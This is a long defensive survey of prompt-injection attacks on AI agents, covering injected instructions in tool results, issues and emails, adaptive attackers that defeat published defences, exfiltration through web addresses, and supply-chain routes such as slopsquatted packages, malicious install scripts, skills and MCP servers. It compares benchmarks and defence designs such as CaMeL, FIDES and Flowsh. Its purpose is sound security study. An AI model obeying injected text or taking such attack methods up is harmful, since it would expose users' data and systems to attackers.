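Spotlighting changes how untrusted text looks to the model. The simplest version puts markers before and after the text, but an attacker can forge them. Another version marks every word, for example by replacing each space with an unusual symbol, and instructs the model not to obey text marked this way. "Delete the old backups" in a manual would then reach the model as "Delete^the^old^backups". A developer can also encode the whole text, which the model then has to decode.

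The harness adds the mark after the attacker has written the text, so the attacker can't easily remove it. But the model still has to read the text to do its task, and the rule about marked text is itself an instruction, which the model might not follow. Spotlighting also suits prose better than code, because spaces at the start of a line affect what a Python program does, and an agent needs a file's exact text to edit it. A developer might therefore leave project files unmarked, although attackers can put instructions there too.

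A related defence, the sandwich, repeats the user's request at the end of the prompt, after the untrusted text. Both defences are easy to add because they change only the prompt.

### The instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Developers teach it by training the model on conversations that contain such conflicts and rewarding answers that follow the source with more authority. The company that built the product usually ranks above the user, who ranks above web pages, files and other tool results. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an order to email a stranger, the model should write the summary and ignore the order.

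The ranking helps less when the instructions don't conflict, such as when a user asks for a package whose documentation contains malicious setup steps. It also depends on the model correctly identifying each instruction's source, and Ye and colleagues found that role labels don't ensure this.

OpenAI's tests suggest that instructions in tool results are harder for a model to resist than those a user types. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the rates from an August 2026 update. About 0.05% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when a user tried to override higher-ranked instructions, compared with 3.77% when the attacker's instructions were in material the agent processed. The two sets of attacks differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

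### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds example attacks to a model's training data. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated system to generate injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and do what the user had asked. The paper reports no significant effect on Gemini's performance on normal tasks.

SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which had been trained to resist prompt injection. Other differences between the two models may explain part of the drop.

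The training covers only the attacks the generator produced. A model might learn to distrust instructions in tool results, or it might only learn what those particular attacks look like. A test with similar attacks can't distinguish the two. Google DeepMind therefore keeps testing Gemini with adaptive attacks, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes.

### Classifiers for text and actions

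A classifier can screen what the agent reads or is about to do, without any change to the agent's own model. An input classifier checks tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. An action classifier checks the agent's tool calls, as in Claude Code's auto mode. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard model that runs just before a tool does.

Input classifiers are hard to tune because attacks are rare. Suppose one catches 95% of malicious tool results and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one result in 10,000 is malicious, the classifier raises about 100 false alarms for every attack. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would then miss more attacks.

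An action classifier can block a harmful command without detecting the attack that caused it. However, it has to distinguish harmful commands from legitimate ones, and a command that uploads files to a server could be theft or an ordinary deployment.

Anthropic combines both kinds of classifier in auto mode and argues that an attack would have to defeat each independently. In its browser tests, 29 of 1,100 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode. But testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not adapted them to auto mode. Both classifiers could also miss an attack in which a routine-looking instruction leads to a routine-looking command.

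Google combines adversarial training with content classifiers and also removes suspicious web addresses. Removing an address can prevent data theft even after an attack has deceived the model, because there is then no address to send the data to.

### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools on material that may contain attacks. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations of user task and attack, covering office work, banking, travel and team chat.

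In a typical case, the user asks for a summary of unread emails, while the attacker wants the user's calendar sent to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. Afterwards, ordinary code checks what changed, such as whether an email was sent or money moved, so the result doesn't depend on grading by another model.

As in tests of secure code, the security score needs to be reported with a second score, which here measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes. The attack success rate can be low because the agent can't do the attacker's task, so AgentDojo checks this by giving the agent the same task as an ordinary user request.

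None of AgentDojo's four settings involves programming, so it provides little evidence about coding agents in particular. *StepGuard* also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that includes GitHub tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. A model that ignored every instruction in its tool results would resist AgentDyn's attacks but fail some of its ordinary tasks.

A low score on AgentDojo can be misleading, mainly because many evaluations use a fixed set of attacks. A developer can adjust a defence until it stops those attacks without making it much better against others. The benchmark's creators also called their original attacks relatively simple, and Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* warns that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

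### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The defences included spotlighting, the sandwich, training against attacks, and classifiers that detect injected text. Most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting and the sandwich had looked strong against fixed attacks but failed over 95% of the time against adaptive ones.

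In Google's tests of defences for Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than the original attacks in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek. In the other eight, the defence may have resisted the adaptive attack, or the original attack may already have worked too well to improve.

### Coding results from 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives detailed results for coding. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with and without the input classifiers that Anthropic calls probes. All the models used extended thinking.

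| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Rates within a column can be compared because the scenarios and number of attempts were the same. Without probes, Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but worse against the stronger one. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Less than six weeks later, Anthropic reported that the stronger attacker succeeded against it in 91% of attempts.

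The probes helped some models much more than others. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate by about four fifths for Opus 5 but by only a fifth for Sonnet 5. Even with the probes on, that attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1.

Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions. The attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact set-up. That argument is reasonable for a company's private workflow, but anyone can install Claude Code and practise attacks on their own copy.

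### A safeguard that increased the risk

The rates for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect the behaviour of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system passes requests to it when a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity risk. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the test with the older attacker. With the stronger attacker, it answered about 64%, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. This safeguard against misuse had made users more exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

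None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the second test led to a successful attack. However, the classifier chose which model answered each request, so it may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5.1 with the easier ones.

These changes also make it risky to compare system cards. Digital Applied (2026) took a coding rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 from Anthropic's June card, which also allowed 200 attempts per scenario. The September card gives 9.70% for the same model, but this figure now includes answers from Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored only 2.09% in June, so something else in the test probably changed too.

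### Comparing companies

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that tests models from several companies against a fixed set of attacks. The attacks come from public competitions, including one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Dziemian (2026) reports that some attempts succeeded against each model. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked on many models and used them in 37 scenarios covering coding, other tool use and control of a computer's screen.

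On this benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest rate among other companies' models. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. The comparison is approximate because the Claude models ran without safeguards designed for prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have included some. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models.

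In the coding scenarios alone, Fable 5.1's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 0.3%. The stronger adaptive attacker succeeded in 57% of single attempts without probes. The two rates come from different scenarios, so their ratio means little, but a company that read only the first could badly underestimate what a determined attacker can do.

Gray Swan keeps adding to the benchmark, and the latest results include 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts is now 4.8%, compared with 2.0% in the earlier results that Schneier reproduced, so models' rates are comparable only within the same edition.

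In OpenAI's own test environments, indirect prompt injection succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates aren't specific to coding, and they measure the share of individual attempts that succeed rather than the chance of success within 15 attempts, so they can't be ranked against Anthropic's or Gray Swan's figures. Google's 9.2% also covers more than coding, comes from Gray Swan rather than a Google system card, and predates Gemini 4.

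Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose system card also has a section on prompt injection. The rates for Fable 5.1 therefore don't describe Anthropic's newest model.

### Old exploits on current models

Twelve of the ROGUE-AI replications rebuild publicly known prompt injection exploits against real products. When Wang and colleagues ran them on their five current models, only 2 of the 180 sessions ended in harm.

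The models' resistance explains only part of this low rate. The injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs. Some replications also lacked a product feature that the original exploit needed. Four of the original exploits, for example, relied on the product displaying an image from the agent's reply, which sent data to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

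Wang and colleagues reran eight of the exploits in later rounds, adding product detail where a replication had lacked it. Five of the eight worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, and between zero and four worked on each of the five current models.

Resistance to old attacks has practical value because real attackers reuse them, as someone did with a researcher's test injection in the Cline case.

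The replications can't show how the models would handle new attacks, because companies may have trained their models on these exploits or similar ones. When Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each of the 108 replications, the models identified the right incident for only 12. The models were therefore probably not just recalling news reports, but a model could learn to refuse a type of attack without being able to name an incident.

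No one revised the twelve exploits after a current model resisted them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in any of its 138 ROGUE-AI sessions with untrusted instructions. But attacks on the same model nearly always succeeded in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, where the attacker could revise its emails after each failure.

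## System designs that limit a deceived agent

No training method or filter stops every injection, so a designer can assume that some will succeed and build the system to limit the harm. Willison quotes a principle from a 2025 paper on design patterns: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The simplest way to follow it is to give the agent fewer capabilities. More elaborate designs keep the capabilities and control which data can reach them.

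### Removing a capability

The lethal trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other damage. It lists three properties: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two in one session. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable method should check its actions.

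One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can access and change a company's live systems. To keep untrusted text away from the agent, the company filters everything it reads by author. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For instance, it can browse the web first, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. Because the web text is still in its context, the agent must also lose the power to change those systems.

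The rule is harder to apply to an agent that fixes bugs in the online shop. It reads code from dependencies (A) and edits the project (C), so it complies only if the project doesn't count as a sensitive system. Even then, an attacker could get the agent to add a flaw that the shop later publishes. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a user may approve a request without reading it.

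Restricting network access removes part of C. A harness can allow connections only to listed sites, but *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent allowed to read a site can also send it data in the web address. An agent may also need GitHub for its work, and it could post data there in a public comment that an attacker can read.

Kim and colleagues tested such restrictions on 17 office tasks, including sorting software issues, running each task three times. The agent used GPT-6.2 Sol. For the attacks, they assumed the worst case, that the attacker controls everything the model outputs once the malicious text has reached it. With no restrictions, the agent completed 48 of 51 ordinary runs, and all 51 attacks succeeded. With a sandbox that allowed common sites and protected important settings files, 3 of 39 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 39 ordinary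 runs instead of 48, mainly because it could not reach sites it needed. The three successful attacks wrote to a settings file that the sandbox had left unprotected.

A stricter sandbox, with read-only files and network access only to package registries, stopped every attack. But the agent couldn't save files, so it couldn't do much programming. It completed 24 of 51 office runs and 6 of 267 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

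Credentials need limits as well. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take. A key restricted to one repository would have prevented the leak that Noma demonstrated. An expiry time limits how long a stolen key works. Cline's attacker may have held the key for weeks before using it, by which time a one-hour key would have expired. Expiry does not stop an injection that takes effect during the session, while the key still works.

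### Permissions fixed in advance

Even a task-specific set of permissions can be too broad, because one part of a task may need to edit code while another only needs to run tests. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) introduces CapScope, a harness that gives each sub-agent its own permissions. Before the agent reads any file's contents, a model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. The harness stores the resulting permissions outside the context, where injected text can't change them.

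The main agent divides the work among sub-agents. The sub-agent that runs the tests can read files and start the test program, but only the sub-agent making the repair can edit the source. If malicious test output gets the testing sub-agent to request an edit, the harness blocks the edit.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs, with injected text in one of five places. They ran each combination three times with the model qwen3.5-flash, for 75 runs per kind of permission.

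| Permissions | Runs in which the attack took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the whole task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| Separate permissions for each sub-agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped because the attacks used ordinary operations inside the project. CapScope took longer partly because the model repeated requests that the harness had refused, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues attribute such cases to permissions that were wider than necessary, or to injected text that influenced which permissions the main agent passed on.

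CapScope can't prevent misuse of a permission that a sub-agent needs for its work. The test program also runs the project's own code, which may be malicious, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

### Two models instead of one

In April 2023, Willison proposed using two models so that the one choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. He describes the idea in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without receiving its contents.

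Google DeepMind's CaMeL paper, published in 2025, identified a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But an attacker who can add text to the notes may get the quarantined model to return a different address, so that the document goes to the attacker.

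CaMeL therefore also controls the data. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and ordinary software called an interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these labels as recording where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

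### A test named in an issue

Suppose a developer on the online shop asks, "Run the test named in issue 214 and tell me whether it passes." The privileged model could write this program before anyone opens the issue:

```python
issue = read_issue(214)
test_name = ask_isolated_model("Which test does this issue name?", issue)
result = run_test(test_name)
show_to_user(result)
```

The interpreter fetches the issue and labels it as text from a member of the public. The isolated model reads it and returns "test_discount". This value came from the issue, so it keeps the issue's label.

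The interpreter now checks the policy for `run_test`. The developer's company might have written one that accepts an untrusted name only if it exactly matches a test already in the project's main version. "test_discount" matches, so the test runs and the developer gets the result.

If the issue also contains an instruction to upload the company's keys, the privileged model never receives it, and the program has no step that uploads anything. The isolated model might try to follow the instruction, but it can only return text. If it returns a command instead of a test name, the policy rejects it.

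### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. CaMeL also enforces its policies on every tool call.

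This doesn't make the values true. Whoever wrote issue 214 could name a test that exists but has nothing to do with the bug. The policy would allow it, and the developer would get a correct result for the wrong test. A policy that checks only the name also can't prevent data loss if the test uses the live database, as in the Replit case.

The labels can also miss some leaks. Suppose a program contacts one website if a private note says "yes" and another if it says "no". Anyone who can see which site it contacted learns what the note says, even though the program never sent the note. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels don't prevent this if they track only the data and not which branch the program takes.

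The guarantee also gives little protection if the user asks the agent to obey a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes two tests in which the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of its tools. With the policies switched off, the attacker's instructions worked because the program already included every action they needed.

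Combining several CaMeL agents creates another gap. One agent may include an untrusted value in its request to a second agent, which then treats the whole request as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by making agents pass such values separately from their instructions.

### Security and completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original AgentDojo tests, with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that two injections succeeded. One was a request for payment in a document that the user had told the agent to follow, and CaMeL doesn't claim to prevent this kind of attack. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, but AgentDojo's automatic check counted this as a successful attack.

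Later tests found that CaMeL reduced task completion much more. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that with its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but its task completion collapsed. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5, so separating the models is not enough without good policies.

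Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect of the fixed plan with no policies switched on. On 112 professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planning seems to reduce the loss. The researchers also had to add a description of every tool's output format, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it hasn't received.

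CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, can catch some failures before the agent acts because it checks the finished plan before the first tool call. If the plan breaks a policy, the model gets an example of the violation and can revise the plan. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, in which the planning model chooses one step at a time and doesn't have to write a complete program in advance. The harness hides untrusted results in variables. The model may open a variable, but its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policies block consequential tool calls from that point.

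The model can often avoid this by asking an isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers. To find out whether an email requests a meeting, it needs only a yes or no. An attacker might make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain a new instruction. A second query can extract the date and time into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. Hiding results in variables reduced this to 21, and enforcing the policies reduced it to zero. The ordinary agent completed 70% to 99% of tasks across the benchmark's four settings, while FIDES with policies completed 41% to 59%. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES's completion rate in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so the improvement between them is more informative than the rates themselves.

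### The published patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quoted, describes six designs, including the dual-model design and a general form of CaMeL's approach.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing through the results |
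| Plan, then execute | The model lists every step before it reads outside text | Change the content of a step |
| Map-reduce | A separate isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | A planner handles variables while an isolated model reads the text | Falsify a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the text | Falsify values inside the program |
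| Context minimisation | The system removes text from the context when it is no longer needed | Influence any step taken before the removal |

An agent can limit the harm from malicious text by completing its plan before it reads anything untrusted, and *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends this pattern for that reason. If the agent plans to send today's schedule to the user's boss, a malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says. Willison's 2025 post on this and related patterns quotes their creators as acknowledging that the patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

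### When the next command depends on the text

That restriction is a serious problem for programming. In the discount example, the developer asks only for a working test, so the agent has to learn from the error message which file to open, and from the file what to change. A program written in advance would need a branch for every bug the agent might find. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. A planner that never reads the data can't complete them reliably, and debugging a function through yes-or-no questions is slow.

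Some jobs given to coding agents don't need this freedom, though. Cline's workflow only had to sort issues. An isolated model could have chosen one label from a short list, and ordinary software could have applied it. An injection in an issue's title might then have produced a wrong label, but it couldn't have run a command.

For real programming, a more promising approach is to let the agent read the text and choose its commands, but control what those commands can affect. Flowsh, a Microsoft system from November 2026, does this for the shell. It runs each command in a sandbox and records every file the command opens and every server it contacts. If any of these sources is labelled untrusted or private, Flowsh gives the same label to everything the command produces. It stores the labels with the files, so they still apply in later sessions.

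Like YoloFS, Flowsh holds back file changes, but it applies them automatically when the command finishes if the policy allows them. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. In the tests, the policy blocked a request if the command depended on both untrusted text and private data that the receiving server had no right to read, so an agent could still download a public manual after reading a stranger's issue.

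On Terminal-Bench, again with GPT-6.2 Sol, Flowsh completed 165 of 267 runs without any approvals, compared with 208 for an unrestricted agent. When a simulated user could approve blocked actions, it completed 181. In 21 of the failed runs with approvals, the task needed a program to keep running in the background. Flowsh stops such programs when each command ends, though this seems fixable. Successful runs with approvals took 34% longer and used 24% more tokens than with the unrestricted agent.

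In March 2026, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* judged that data-flow tracking was too slow for agents that must respond quickly. In a separate speed test, Flowsh took 0.4 to 1 second per command, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the unrestricted sandbox. That delay is small for a programming task that takes several minutes.

The security results come from the office tasks, where Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks without asking anyone for approval, even though the attacker controlled the model's output. This fits the low rates of harm that Wang and colleagues found with data-flow tracking. Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 18 ordinary runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that also used untrusted public data, but only 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and private data. Coding agents often face this last combination.

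Terminal-Bench doesn't test that combination, because Kim and colleagues labelled its project files as trusted and public. They also labelled package registries as trusted, so a malicious package from one would not have made a command untrusted. The completion rate therefore applies to an agent working in a project its owner already trusts.

The policy also let commands that had read untrusted text change most files in the project. Without this permission, an agent would be of little use after looking up a manual, but it means an injection could still sabotage the shop's code. The altered file would keep its untrusted label, so a company could require a person to review such files before release. However, Flowsh gives one label to everything a command produces, so reviewers would probably have to check many harmless files too.

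### Writing the policies

Someone also has to decide which sources are trusted and what each tool may do with data from them. The CaMeL paper lists writing and maintaining these policies among the system's limitations. Willison is wary of any design that expects ordinary users to do this, and says that after two decades in application security he still doesn't fully understand Amazon's system for cloud permissions.

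Default policies help but can be crude. Flowsh gives each website a single label, so a GitHub comment from a stranger gets the same label as one from the project's maintainer. CapScope has a model propose the permissions instead. In two of its seven failed repairs, that model had left out permission to edit the source code.

A policy that is too strict leads to more approval prompts, and eventually to approval fatigue. Asking about every call whose safety the harness could not guarantee produced 9.7 prompts per completed Terminal-Bench task, and Flowsh reduced this to 0.4. In 39 of 45 attack runs on the office tasks, Flowsh's first approval request concerned the attack itself. But the simulated user always recognised the attack, and Kim and colleagues have not tested whether real people would make better decisions when a prompt shows where the data came from.

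## Harmful packages, skills and tool servers

The tests of Flowsh treated package registries as trusted, as most developers do. But almost anyone can publish to these registries. An agent that installs a package, a skill or an MCP server brings in a stranger's code, which can do harm even if the model would refuse every malicious instruction.

### Code that runs on installation

Suppose the agent fixing the online shop's discount test finds that a currency package is missing and runs a command to install it. The package manager, the program that fetches packages, looks up the package's name in a registry, downloads it and then does the same for every package that one depends on. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

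Some packages include an installation script, for example to compile part of the code, and the script runs before anyone has read it. The rest of the package runs when a program first imports it, and the agent's next test will probably import it.

Attackers used such a script in early 2026, after obtaining the npm publishing credentials of a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes how the malicious release fetched a remote-control program suited to the victim's operating system. The package name and registry were correct, so checking them would not have helped.

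In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, used AI tools already installed on victims' machines to look for secrets. The attack didn't depend on the developer installing Nx through an agent. An agent that can read all of a person's files is also useful to malware on the same machine. Approval prompts give little protection here, because malware that starts the agent can usually turn them off.

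### Invented package names

A language model can write a plausible package name that doesn't exist. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and does little harm. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent, so that the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker could therefore find the persistent names by asking a model the questions its users ask.

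The best models have barely improved on this measure. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, compared with 3.59% for the best model in the earlier study. The open model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 4.8%, within the range of the commercial models. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. npm and PyPI, the main Python registry, block some names, but they don't review first uploads, and registration is free.

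### Whether looking up the name helps

The models in those two studies answered from memory, but an agent can search first. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, tested this with GitHub repositories rather than packages. They asked Cursor's command-line agent for recent projects by name. It found the right repository in 93.4% of runs when it searched the web and in 0.9% when it didn't. It skipped the search in 32% of runs. A harness could require the search.

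Supplying package information with the prompt also helps. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this cut the average share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across the models tested. Some of those models were very small, so the reduction matters more than the remaining rate.

Checking only that a name exists is a much weaker defence, because the name will pass as soon as an attacker registers it. An existing package can also be the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of a model recommending `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last released in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. Schipper also looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of invented packages, and all four were on PyPI.

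*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages. Counting only names that don't exist therefore understates how often models recommend the wrong package. A useful search has to confirm that the package does what the task needs and comes from the expected project, for instance by following the link in that project's official documentation.

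### Experiments and confirmed malware

The best-known slopsquatting cases are experiments. In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under a name that models had invented. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, though download counts can include automated copying.

In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered `react-codeshift`, an unclaimed package name that blends two real ones. The name had first appeared in a set of 47 skills written by a language model. People copied and modified the skills, and the name spread to 237 GitHub repositories, according to the developer site DZone. The registry also recorded attempts by agents to install it. Nobody had planted the name, but an attacker could have exploited it simply by registering it before Eriksen did.

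Confirmed malicious use is much rarer. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 were registered within about six months. One of those packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, so more of them may have been malicious. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware. These findings don't show that anyone installed malware because a model had invented its name.

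DZone also lists `unused-imports` as a confirmed malicious package. But its name imitates the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, and a person could confuse the two without a model's help. Counting every lookalike package as slopsquatting would overstate how well established the problem is.

### Wrong sources and old versions

An agent often takes package names from a project's own files rather than from memory. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of harness and model on small Python projects whose setup files contained a problem. The user asked the agent to install the dependencies and check that the project worked. Bagmar and Saraf counted the problem as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything.

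| Problem in the project's files | Combinations that caught it in at least 90% of runs |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 9 of 9 |
| Plausible variant, such as a missing hyphen | 5 of 9 |
| Untrusted registry on the public internet | 3 of 9 |
| Untrusted registry on the local machine | 1 of 9 |
| Extra registry named inside the dependency list | 1 of 9 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 9 |

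The agents were much better at noticing a strange name than a strange source, perhaps because many companies use their own registries. In 68 of the 91 runs where the agents installed a wrongly named package, they corrected or reported the mistake afterwards, when an attacker's script would already have run.

The harness mattered as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the local registry in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the registry was on the public internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI but in none in Claude Code. A company therefore can't assume that a model that is careful in one product will be as careful in another.

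Security instructions helped only with the problem they named. Telling the agent to check names and sources did not make it better at refusing vulnerable versions. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions against known vulnerabilities, it refused one such version in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. They found that automatically checking names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gap. Ordinary software can run this check every time, so it doesn't depend on the model.

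### Skills and MCP servers

A skill can do harm through its instructions or its scripts. A malicious skill's instructions might include running an installer during setup, which looks normal because many legitimate skills do the same. A skill can also do harm without stealing anything, like the one tested in Clawdrain, which only ran up the user's bill.

An MCP server publishes tools with names and descriptions, which the harness adds to the model's context. The model uses the description to decide when to call a tool and what to send it. A misleading description can lead the model to send information the tool doesn't need. The server can also misuse information it does need, and the model may have no way to detect this. An MCP server for email, for example, could send every message correctly while also copying it to someone else.

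ClawHub, a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, shows how hard it is to screen such components. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis that ran three scanners on 67,453 submissions. Of the skills that at least one scanner considered malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner, and 0.69% were flagged by all three. One scanner looked mainly for bundled malware, while another assessed what a skill's instructions meant. A clean result from one scanner is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe. Some of the disagreement may come from false alarms, so these figures don't show how many skills were malicious.

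In the ROGUE-AI experiments, untrusted components caused more harm than any other cause. Wang and colleagues ran 13 replications in which a tool, skill, package or similar component was malicious or changed after approval. The share of sessions with harm ranged from 49% for GPT-5.6-luna to 73% for GPT-5.6-sol, and was zero in the controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 62% of these sessions, although it had caused none in its sessions with untrusted instructions.

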